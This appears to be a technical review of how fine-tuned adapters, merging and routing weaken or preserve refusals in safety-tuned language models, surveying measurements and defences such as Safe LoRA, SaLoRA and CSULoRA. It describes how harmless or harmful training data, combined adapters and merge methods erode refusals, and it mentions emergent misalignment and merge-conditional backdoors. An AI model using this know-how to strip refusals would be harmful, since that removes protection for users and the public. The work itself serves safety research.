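Two common merging rules are meant to reduce conflicts between adapters. Hugging Face's *Model merging* defines TIES as trimming redundant entries, choosing a sign for each remaining position, and averaging only the entries with that sign. DARE deletes entries at random and scales up the rest to compensate. In Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, a program that keeps 20% of the entries divides them by 0.2, making each five times as large.

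Routing keeps the adapters separate and adds a trained component, the router, that selects among them while the model runs. In its general form, the router gives each adapter a weight that depends on the input:

output = Wx + g₁(x)·s₁·B₁A₁x + g₂(x)·s₂·B₂A₂x

If g₁ is 1 and g₂ is 0, only the first adapter acts. A merged adapter applies the same correction to every prompt, whereas a router can choose different adapters for harmful and harmless prompts, or for two wordings of the same request. Safety tests of a routed model therefore cover only the adapter choices that the test prompts trigger.

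Serving software restricts which of these an operator can use. vLLM currently allows one adapter per prompt, so an operator who wants a combination has to merge the adapters beforehand. For models that also accept images or sound, an operator can set a default adapter for each type of input. Because of the one-adapter limit, vLLM applies neither default if a prompt contains two types of input that each have one.

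When adapters are summed, their corrections to any single matrix add up exactly, but their effects on the answer generally don't, as was also the case with transplanted layers. Two adapters that each leave refusals intact could therefore still weaken refusals when combined.

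## What a single task adapter does to refusals

Whether a single adapter leaves refusals intact depends on its training data and the base model. After training on harmless data, one model went from giving no unsafe answers to giving them nearly a third of the time, while others stayed about as safe or became safer.

The concern dates from 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average, although the data was innocuous, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). Later studies have measured the effect on newer models and with low-rank adapters.

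### Measurements on safety-tuned models

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, trained ordinary low-rank adapters for four chat models with one pass through the Alpaca data. They tested each model on 30% of the AdvBench prompts and labelled the answers using Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The table gives the percentage labelled unsafe.

| Model | No adapter | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
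|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 31.7 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8 | 82.5 | 71.7 |

Every model got worse, including Mistral, whose refusals were already weak. The training data made a large difference. When Li, Si and colleagues trained Llama-2-chat-7B on everyday reasoning questions instead of the Alpaca data, between 5.8% and 8.5% of its answers were unsafe, depending on the adapter's rank.

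A broader study found smaller and less consistent changes. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained adapters of rank 16 and 64 for four instruction-tuned models on five harmless datasets. They tested the adapted models on 1,840 harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 3 again classified the answers. The next table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for four of the datasets. Each figure comes from the version that scored best on its task, which is the one an operator would probably deploy.

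| Training task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k (science reasoning) | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC (multiple choice) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

With 1,840 prompts and rates near 6%, sampling error alone can produce a difference of about 1.5 points, so several of these changes are indistinguishable from zero. Among the Llama models, the clearest rise is in the smallest model on BoolQ. Qwen3-4B, which started at 27.0%, became much safer on three of the four tasks.

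The two high ARC figures for the Qwen models are misleading. Training on ARC taught these models to answer with a single letter, and they often did the same when asked something harmful. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. The models had largely lost the ability to answer in prose, so these answers show neither harmful compliance nor intact refusal behaviour. Some of the low BoolQ figures for the Qwen models may have the same problem, since that task trains one-word answers.

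The best example of refusals surviving training is Llama-3.1-8B on Science10k, where accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.1% while the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. Averaged over the adapter settings, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe after training as before. Neither this study nor the one by Li, Si and colleagues scored refusals of harmless prompts, so their results can't show whether the refusal gap held.

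Fraser and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, then tested them on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of judge. Theirs checked whether the model fulfilled the request, whereas Llama Guard checks for unsafe content. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both judges to their Alpaca adapters, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

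Testing an adapter on only one set of prompts can also be misleading, because another set may give the opposite result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer unsafe answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent.

### Domain adapters on models that never learned to refuse

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, make a much stronger claim, that a domain adapter leaves the model "without refusal behavior". They trained about 80 adapters of rank 32, covering eight fields such as medicine, law and chemistry. They tested the adapted models on 50 harmful questions per field, plus the harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench. On average over seven models, 69.8% of the attacks succeeded. When the researchers mixed safety examples into the training data, 1.4% succeeded.

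All seven models were pretrained only, so they had no refusal training for an adapter to undo. Arazzi and colleagues acknowledge this and chose such models so that any refusals would have to come from the adapter. The 69.8% therefore shows that domain training doesn't create refusals, but not whether it removes them.

The claim is also worded too strongly. The 69.8% is an average of three measures, two from safety classifiers and one from a search for refusal phrases. The phrase search still found refusals in 8% to 20% of the answers, depending on the model.

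One comparison in the paper does use an instruction-tuned base, where attacks succeeded 54.14% of the time on average. The comparison doesn't include the same base without an adapter, so it is unclear how much of that rate the adapters caused. The paper's main result matters to an operator who builds on a pretrained model and expects a domain adapter to add refusals. For safety-tuned models, the before-and-after measurements above are better evidence.

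### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Li, Si and colleagues propose that the adapter changes the features that trigger the model's refusal mechanism, so the mechanism no longer activates. To test this, they trained a probe on each layer of the original Llama-2-chat-7B to distinguish harmful prompts, paired with safe answers, from harmless ones. They then applied the same probes to the model with an adapter attached. Accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer.

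They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Let X be the states that enter a layer during harmless training, and let W_S be the part of the layer's weights that responds most to harmful prompts. Let G describe how the training loss changes with the layer's output. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is then GXᵀ, and its overlap with the safety-related weights is:

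W_S(GXᵀ)ᵀ = (W_S X)Gᵀ

If harmless prompts also activate W_S, then W_S X is not zero. The overlap is at least the size of W_S X multiplied by the smallest singular value of G, which is the smallest factor by which G stretches any list of numbers. Training on harmless prompts would therefore disturb the safety-related weights even though nothing in the data concerns safety.

This argument doesn't guarantee any overlap if the smallest singular value is zero. Any overlap would mean only that training changes these weights, which could strengthen or weaken refusals. That is consistent with the mixed results of Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

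The probe result is also ambiguous, because a drop in probe accuracy shows that features moved, but not that the model became less safe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared adapters trained on Alpaca with adapters trained on safety data for the same number of steps. The safety-trained adapters reduced the accuracy of a probe fitted to the original model more, perhaps because they moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. Moreover, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal hardly changed even in models trained to comply with harmful requests.

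Preventing the shift provides better evidence for the feature-shift explanation. Li, Si and colleagues designed SaLoRA, a modified adapter that keeps its update away from the features of harmful prompts. At rank 32 on Llama-2-chat-7B, 4.4% of answers were unsafe with SaLoRA, compared with 31.7% with an ordinary adapter. But the prompts used to build SaLoRA and those used to test it both came from AdvBench, and Arazzi and colleagues found that it made no difference to attack success in the domains they tested. The explanation is plausible for Alpaca adapters on Llama-2, but there is little evidence for it elsewhere.

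### What makes the loss larger or smaller

The content of the training data seems to matter more than training itself. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on those answers. Harmful compliance was much lower than after training on the original answers, and on Dolly it was only slightly above the untuned model's. This suggests that refusals weaken mainly when the adapter has to learn unfamiliar content or a new style. Earlier work that Fraser and colleagues cite found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting weakened safety the most. Mathematical data does not always have a large effect, however, as training on GSM8K changed Llama-3.1-8B by less than two points.

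Studies disagree on how the length of training affects safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and recovered later. In the open models that Fraser and colleagues tested, compliance with harmful requests either kept rising or stayed high. Stopping early is therefore an unreliable precaution, and in the first study it would often have produced the least safe version.

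Adapter rank shows no consistent effect on safety. In three of the four models that Li, Si and colleagues trained on Alpaca, the rank-32 adapter weakened safety less than the rank-16 one. On the everyday-reasoning data, 7.8%, 5.8% and 8.5% of answers were unsafe at ranks 16, 32 and 64. This is unsurprising, since a low rank doesn't limit how strongly an adapter can change the output.

Few researchers have studied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Li, Si and colleagues used 0.0002. Fraser and colleagues used a tenth of that and still saw large rises, so a low learning rate is not enough by itself to protect refusals. The two studies also differ in their models, judges and length of training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

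Restricting the adapter to attention weights doesn't guarantee safety either, although the transplant experiments suggested that changing feed-forward weights would be more dangerous. Arazzi and colleagues report that the original SaLoRA experiments adapted only the query and value weights in attention. If the ordinary adapters in that comparison did the same, changing attention weights alone was enough to raise Llama-2-chat-7B from 0.0% to 31.7%.

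A safety reminder in the prompt can offset some of the loss. In tests by Li, Si and colleagues, adding one cut unsafe answers from 31.7% to 9.4% for Llama-2-chat-7B with the rank-32 adapter, but it did not help Mistral (71.7% without the reminder and 72.2% with it). System prompts and chat templates also affect refusals, so an operator who attaches an adapter and changes the template at the same time can't tell which one caused a change in refusals.

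In Arazzi and colleagues' experiments, adding safety examples to the training mix had the largest effect, reducing attack success to 1.4% even on models with no earlier refusal training. It also lowered accuracy on domain questions by an average of 2.8 points. But only the person training the adapter can add these examples, and an operator who downloads a finished adapter usually can't see what went into it.

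### Harmful training data and emergent misalignment

Even small numbers of harmful examples weaken refusals far more reliably than harmless ones do. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, found the damage from harmless tuning "inconsistent across datasets and hyperparameters". They therefore mixed 1,000 unsafe examples into 19,000 harmless ones and trained rank-16 adapters for the attention weights only. The share of AdvBench requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 2.7% to 60.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 2.5% to 48.9% for Gemma-3-4B. They detected refusals by matching phrases, but errors from this method are unlikely to explain such large increases.

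Training a model on one narrow kind of harmful data can also make it behave harmfully well beyond that subject, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to many unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported the same effect with adapters of very low rank, so using a small adapter does not prevent it either.

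These results shouldn't be counted as evidence about harmless task adapters, because the training data was harmful. The symptom also differs, since a model with emergent misalignment may give harmful answers to ordinary questions. A test that contains only harmful requests would miss that.

### Variation between runs

A single safety score for a tuned model is imprecise because it can change with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, the model fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. On 440 prompts, that is a difference of about 40 requests between models that most papers would describe identically.

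Scores also varied across repeated tests of the same model, and generally varied more for tuned models than for the originals. Given the same request to insult Asian students, one tuned model refused in one run and produced racist abuse in another. An operator who tests each prompt once could easily miss the abusive answer.

Even so, the rises that Fraser and colleagues measured in open models were larger than this variation, so unlucky seeds don't explain the loss of safety in their experiments. But the one- and two-point changes in the Vishnubhotla table could disappear, or change sign, if someone trained the same adapters again.

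The same team also tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the tuned model complied with harmful requests less often than the original. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after tuning. If so, an operator who trains adapters without such measures shouldn't expect the same result.

### Publicly shared adapters

Researchers train most of the adapters in these experiments themselves, whereas operators often download them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) comes closest to an audit of public models, comparing fine-tuned models from Hugging Face with their instruction-tuned originals. On average, eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.9 points worse on safety and 2.6 points better on accepting harmless requests. A smaller group derived from Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety but refused more harmless requests.

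The Llama average depends heavily on two of the eight models. One is the pretrained version of Llama-3.2-1B, which isn't fine-tuned and scored 17.5 points worse. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and without the next worst model as well, it is 1.3. The safety score may also be rather insensitive to refusals, because a model deliberately edited to remove them lost only 1.9 points. Han and Takahashi selected well-documented models by hand and included several tuning methods besides adapters, so their averages can't represent public adapters in general.

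Arazzi and colleagues tested 14 adapters from Hugging Face and found that 51.4% of the answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. But nine of the adapters were made for pretrained models and the other five were built to remove refusals, so the figure doesn't measure what an ordinary public adapter does to a safety-tuned model.

*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 public adapters at random and checked whether each matched its base model and had an update large enough to matter. Only six passed, and the most common failure was a mismatch with the base model. The study did not address refusals. Nobody appears to have measured refusals before and after attaching a representative sample of public adapters, so we don't know how the adapters that operators use typically affect them.

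## What happens when several adapters are active

Separate tests of two adapters don't settle how a model behaves with both, even if each test is accurate. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever some internal refusal score is above 0.5, and a certain harmful request scores 1.0 on the backbone. A legal adapter lowers the score by 0.3, and so does a house-style adapter:

one adapter: 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the model refuses

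both adapters: 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the model helps

Testing every pair of adapters can also miss a drop in safety that appears only when more are active. If three adapters each lower a score of 1.0 by 0.2, any two leave it at 0.6, but all three bring it down to 0.4. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about merging in general. Testing every triple as well would require many more tests, since ten adapters form 45 pairs and 120 triples.

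Neural networks are nonlinear, so the joint effect of several adapters can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and two harmful effects may even cancel. Tang and colleagues list several ways in which adapters can conflict. Opposing updates partly cancel, and updates in the same direction can overshoot. One adapter can also shift the model's internal state on another adapter's prompts, even when the two updates barely overlap in the weights. The damage can be unequal, and a maths adapter may harm a safety adapter more than the reverse. The paper's figures come from a simulator and pilot runs, so they don't show how often these conflicts happen in practice.

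### Losses in task ability

*Audit Before You Merge* tested four public adapters that passed its checks (maths, code, general language tasks and medicine) by adding them all to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength, which researchers call naive merging. Accuracy fell from 0.707 to 0.603 on GSM8K and from 0.628 to 0.445 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Both tests measure task ability rather than refusal.

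The paper also gives scores for single adapters, which allow a rough check on whether losses add up. On GSM8K, the code, maths, general and medical adapters alone changed accuracy by −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points. These changes sum to −10.6, close to the merged model's loss of 10.4. The match is probably partly luck, because the changes from adding adapters one at a time fit less well. The general adapter lowered accuracy by 5.3 points alone but by only 2.2 when it was added to the code and maths adapters. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, two adapters alone changed GSM8K accuracy by +2.9 and −13.3 points, which sum to −10.4, but the merged model lost only 5.1.

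The HumanEval results can't show whether the adapters' effects add up, because three of the four adapters have no HumanEval scores of their own. The code adapter alone lowered the score by 3.0 points, and the merge lowered it by 18.3.

Merging the Llama adapters at half strength brought GSM8K back to 0.705 and HumanEval to 0.561. Halving both adapters in the toy model similarly leaves its score at 0.7. But half strength also weakens the adapters' intended effects, which is a problem if one of them is responsible for the model's refusals.

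A defective adapter did far more damage. In a repeat run, the model scored 0.615 on GSM8K with the four checked adapters, but adding a fifth cut the score to 0.381. The fifth adapter's public page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its developer had trained it on Llama 3. A behavioural check on ten short prompts missed the problem because the adapter changed the model's next-token probabilities no more than some of the sound adapters did. The mismatch was visible only in the base-model name in the adapter's configuration file.

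### Refusals after ordinary merging

Merging ordinary task models can leave refusals almost unchanged. As a control, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five task models in all ten possible pairs, and on average the merged models complied with almost no AdvBench requests. But AdvBench requests are blunt and easy to refuse, so this test could miss a moderate weakening. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) ran a control on HarmBench, where the base model had more room to get worse. The base model's safety score was 71.25%, and it was 73.75% after merging in a coding model and a multilingual model.

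Other merges do lose safety. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports that plain averaging of whole models based on LLaMA-3 8B kept nearly all of their task performance but substantially worsened their safety scores. In the transcripts, merged models tended to behave like the most permissive model that went into them. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) also shows that adapters that each pass inspection can weaken refusals when combined.

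When one of the merged adapters is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, the merging method greatly affects how often it refuses. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained five rank-16 adapters for Qwen 3.5 models, one each for maths, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety, then merged all five. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that the 4-billion-parameter model refused. "Best length" means that each adapter's training stopped when it did best on held-out examples from its own field.

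| Merging method | Best length | Five times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Greedy selection | 23.0 | 7.0 |
| Scaled sum | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| TIES | 53.5 | 64.0 |
| DARE with TIES | 53.5 | 61.5 |

Simple averaging gives each adapter a weight of one fifth, so only a fifth of the safety update remains. TIES leaves trimmed entries out of the average, so it dilutes an update less where the other adapters change little. Greedy selection adds adapters one at a time and keeps each only if the merged model's score improves. That score measures accuracy, so Kozodoi and colleagues suspect that the procedure sometimes discards the safety adapter. An operator who chose a merge by task accuracy could also discard it. The table compares merging methods only with each other, so it doesn't show how much refusal each merge lost relative to the safety adapter alone.

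The relative size of the updates also matters. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, one to refuse jailbreaks and one to grade how harmful medical prompts are. The refusal model alone refused 88.0% of jailbreaks and 26.2% of harmless prompts, a gap of 61.8 percentage points. After the two models were averaged, the merged model refused 81.1% and 19.0%, a gap of 62.1 points, so it still separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as the refusal model did. But accuracy at grading harm fell from 77.0% to 12.7%.

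The refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update in every layer, because it came from far more training data. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to match the grading data, the refusal model alone refused 77.0% of jailbreaks. Merging it with the grading model reduced that to 29.2% using DARE with TIES, and to 58.8% using plain averaging. The smaller data set also made the refusal model itself weaker, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of update size. The results still suggest that the most permissive model need not dominate a merge, and that merging is more likely to weaken a small safety update than a large one.

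The updates interfered without pointing in opposing directions. Their cosine similarity was 0.011, so they were almost at right angles (orthogonal). Two unrelated updates with a billion entries each would nearly always have a cosine close to zero, so a low value is weak evidence that a merge is safe.

Changing a safety adapter's weight in a mix can have a very uneven effect. In *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) combined a safety adapter with a task adapter that had badly weakened Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals. The two weights always summed to 1. GPT-4 scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage of answers scored 5, the most harmful.

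| Weight of safety adapter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful answers (%) | 44.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 32.9 | 2.0 |

The first three steps together removed 11.3 points, and the last removed 30.9. This resembles the threshold in the toy model, though the task adapter's weight fell from 1 to 0.6 over the same range, which may account for part of the drop. At 0.4, the model also refused more harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The study used at most 30 training examples per adapter, so the exact position of the drop is unreliable. Still, slightly diluting a safety adapter in a merge could remove most of its protection if its original weight was just past such a drop.

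### Safety as an adapter of its own

Some researchers propose delivering safety training as an adapter. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, without mixing in general data. They attached the adapters to models that already had ordinary safety tuning. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on WildJailbreak, followed by accuracy on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and MATH-500 (competition maths).

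| Model | WildJailbreak, without | WildJailbreak, with | MMLU, without | MMLU, with | MATH-500, without | MATH-500, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05 | 7.80 | 70.43 | 69.47 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30 | 0.45 | 54.48 | 53.49 | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70 | 7.15 | 56.81 | 53.36 | 10.0 | 12.6 |

The adapters blocked most jailbreaks while lowering task scores only slightly for Qwen and Llama, and somewhat more for Mistral. Full fine-tuning on the same safety data did much more damage. It cut Llama's MMLU score to 9.34, and models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. The task scores are weak evidence about whether the adapters also cause over-refusal, because exam questions rarely sound dangerous.

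Mou and colleagues attribute the safety adapter's small effect on the backbone's abilities to orthogonality. In their measurements, the adapter acts mostly along directions that the backbone's weights use little, and it overlaps with those weights less than code or finance adapters do. This explanation may be right, but it doesn't imply that the safety adapter is orthogonal to a task adapter added later. The Gemma merges also show that nearly orthogonal updates can still interfere.

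A removable safety adapter is convenient, but its main weakness is that the server may not load it. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B goes from 0.45% successful jailbreaks back to 18.30%, as in the "without" column. The backbone is unchanged, so a check that its weights match the tested ones would still pass. vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, so selecting a task adapter leaves the safety adapter out. Merging the two risks diluting the safety adapter's effect.

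### Whether an adapter's effect stays in one domain

Interference would matter less if each adapter affected only its own subject. The best test of this uses adapters meant to change refusals in a single domain. In *PALETTE*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) consider a provider that lets verified professionals, such as vaccine researchers, ask questions that the model would normally refuse. Each adapter should relax refusals in the authorised domain and leave refusals in every other domain unchanged. The table gives refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

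| Authorised domain | Chemical | Biological | Cyber | General harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no adapter) | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Chemical | 0.072 | 0.752 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Biological | 0.877 | 0.101 | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| Cyber | 0.935 | 0.854 | 0.029 | 0.852 |

Each adapter's effect is mostly confined to its own domain, but not entirely. Authorising chemical questions hardly affects cyber refusals, but it raises the share of biological questions that the model answers without refusing from 6.7% to 24.8%. The cyber adapter's effect spreads more widely, raising the share of general harm questions that the model doesn't refuse from 0.7% to 14.8%.

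Confining the adapter's effects this closely also took deliberate training. Tan and colleagues trained it to leave the model's internal state unchanged on prompts from other domains. When they left one of these domains out of the training, refusals in that domain usually held if it was unrelated to the authorised domain, but weakened if the two were close. An ordinary task adapter has had no such training, so there is less reason to expect its effects to stay within its subject.

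If an adapter does almost nothing outside its domain, combining several should be fairly safe. In one test, merging the adapters for hate and disinformation lowered the refusal rates in those two categories to 0.066 and 0.122, while the rates in the other categories held steady. Tan and colleagues caution that closely related domains may need extra measures to resolve conflicts. If the off-target drops in the table added up, merging the chemical and cyber adapters would lower the refusal rate for biological requests from 0.933 to 0.673, although neither adapter is meant to affect it.

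## Building and correcting adapters so that refusals survive

Someone who trains an adapter can protect refusals by changing the data or restricting the update. An operator who downloads a finished adapter can only edit its weights or add something to the model around it. Researchers have published methods for both situations. Most restore nearly all the lost refusals in their developers' tests, but other researchers have had much less success with them.

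### Adding safety examples to the training data

The simplest protection is to add harmful requests paired with safe answers to the training data, which is how Arazzi and colleagues reduced attack success to 1.4%. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) compared their own method with this one. They trained an adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, after which 95.8% of the model's answers to harmful prompts contained no refusal phrase. Adding ten safety examples to the same training data cut that to 1.2%.

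The number of safety examples has to grow with the dataset, though. When Hsu and colleagues trained on about 50,000 harmless Alpaca records, they apparently still added only ten safety examples. 80% of answers contained no refusal phrase, compared with 86.7% for an unprotected adapter. They count this against the method, but ten examples are only 0.02% of that dataset. Bianchi and colleagues, who proposed the method, reported gains from adding 3%.

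### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA edits a finished adapter and needs no training data. It does need two sets of weights for the backbone, one from before safety training and one from after. For each matrix that the adapter changes, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.
2. Build the projection P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which keeps the part of an update that lies in the directions V spans and removes the rest.
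3. Compute the cosine similarity between the adapter's update BA and its projected version P·BA.
4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace BA with P·BA. Otherwise leave the update alone.

The idea is that V represents what safety training changed, so an update that conflicts with V has probably damaged those changes. The corrected adapter keeps its original rank and can be swapped like any other.

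In their most realistic test, Hsu and colleagues trained adapters to summarise dialogues using 1,000 harmless examples, with and without 100 harmful ones mixed in. The table gives the overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-1, in per cent) and the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered without a refusal phrase.

| Adapter | Llama-2-7B: summaries | Llama-2-7B: no refusal | Llama-3-8B: summaries | Llama-3-8B: no refusal |
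|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 3.0 | 28.7 | 6.4 |
| Harmless data | 49.6 | 9.7 | 49.0 | 7.3 |
| Harmless data, then Safe LoRA | 51.0 | 3.9 | 47.6 | 7.0 |
| Harmful examples included | 50.7 | 45.5 | 49.4 | 20.6 |
| Harmful examples, then Safe LoRA | 49.8 | 8.8 | 49.0 | 10.3 |
| Harmful and ten safety examples | 50.2 | 10.3 | 48.9 | 8.5 |

Safe LoRA removed most of the damage with little loss in summary quality, but so did training with ten safety examples. The two methods differ by about five answers out of 330 on Llama-2, and by about six in the other direction on Llama-3. Safe LoRA's advantage is that it works without retraining.

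On Alpaca, Safe LoRA cut the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 86.7% to 6.7%, while general answer quality rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. GPT-4 gave the uncorrected adapter's answers an average harmfulness score of 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many of the answers without a refusal phrase gave little harmful help.

The result for the adapter trained only on harmful examples looks even better but is weaker evidence for the correction. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer of this adapter, and the corrected Llama-2 model matched the original almost exactly. For both models, 3.0% of answers lacked a refusal phrase, and the quality scores were 6.34 and 6.31. Deleting the adapter would have given the same result. Because this adapter had no useful skill to preserve, the test can't distinguish a precise correction from near-total removal.

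The projection formula also has a problem when V is square, as it is for the matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B. If V has an inverse, P is the identity matrix and P·BA is just BA, so the correction does nothing. Otherwise, VᵀV has no inverse either, and P is undefined. The exact version still changed the model in their tests, presumably because of rounding or a software detail that the formula omits.

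They mostly use a faster approximation, which takes 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. C rescales the part of the update that it keeps, so it is not a true projection. If V had a single direction of strength 0.5, C would halve an update along that direction, whereas a projection would leave it unchanged. Some of Safe LoRA's effect may therefore come from shrinking the adapter in the flagged layers. *SafeMERGE* (2025) keeps the similarity test but, instead of projecting, blends each flagged layer with the matching layer of a safe model.

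### CSULoRA

Projection deletes everything outside the chosen directions, including anything the adapter learned about its task there. CSULoRA, by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, shrinks those parts instead. It starts from the same difference V, but takes only its strongest input and output directions, enough to account for 95% of V's squared size. It then splits the adapter's update into four blocks, according to whether each part lies inside these directions on both sides, on the input side only, on the output side only, or on neither. The block inside on both sides stays as it is. CSULoRA multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), where:

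λ = squared size of the block / (squared size of the fully aligned block + 0.05 × squared size of the whole update)

Finally it compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank. The method involves no training and no threshold.

A two-number example makes the difference clearer. Suppose an update is (0.3, 0.4) and the first axis is the aligned direction. Hard projection gives (0.3, 0). A softer rule chooses a new second number y that balances staying close to 0.4 against being small:

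minimise ½(y − 0.4)² + ½λy², which gives y = 0.4 / (1 + λ)

If the penalty has the same weight as the change, λ is 1 and the result is (0.3, 0.2). CSULoRA computes λ from the update itself:

λ = 0.16 / (0.09 + 0.05 × 0.25) = 1.56, so y = 0.4 / 2.56 = 0.156

The corrected update is (0.3, 0.156). If the second number had been 0.1, CSULoRA would have reduced it only to 0.09, because it shrinks a block less when the block is small relative to the aligned part. λ cannot exceed 20, so at least 1/21 of every block remains before the final compression.

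Safe LoRA might leave this update unchanged. The cosine between (0.3, 0.4) and (0.3, 0) is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.35 used in the summarising test. Safe LoRA would replace the update with (0.3, 0) only if the threshold were above 0.6.

### SaLoRA

SaLoRA works during training. Li, Si and colleagues first run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the backbone and record each adapted layer's output. They take the 32 strongest directions in those outputs as the columns of a matrix U, and build a fixed module that removes anything along them:

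C = I − UUᵀ

output = Wx + C(BA − B₀A₀)x

I is the identity matrix, and B₀A₀ is the adapter's starting value. Subtracting it lets training begin from the backbone's behaviour. Whatever the adapter learns, its contribution to that layer's output stays orthogonal to the recorded safety directions. This protects only that layer, because the adapter can still change the rest of the state, and later layers compute their own safety features from that state.

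The fixed module makes training harder, so Li, Si and colleagues use samples from the task to choose the starting values of the trained matrices. Without this step, SaLoRA did worse than an ordinary adapter on commonsense questions. The step added about 7 minutes to a 3-hour training run. A finished SaLoRA adapter takes up twice the storage of an ordinary one because the server needs both the trained matrices and their starting values.

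After Alpaca training at rank 32, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 1.4% of harmful prompts with SaLoRA, 6.7% with Safe LoRA and 8.7% with an unprotected adapter. The rates for Mistral were 36.5%, 66.7% and 71.7%. SaLoRA left Mistral safer than before fine-tuning, when the rate was 47.8%. In a separate experiment on commonsense questions, Llama-2-chat-7B averaged 62.3% accuracy with SaLoRA and 60.5% with an ordinary adapter of the same rank, so SaLoRA didn't reduce accuracy there.

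### Safety vectors and a direct comparison

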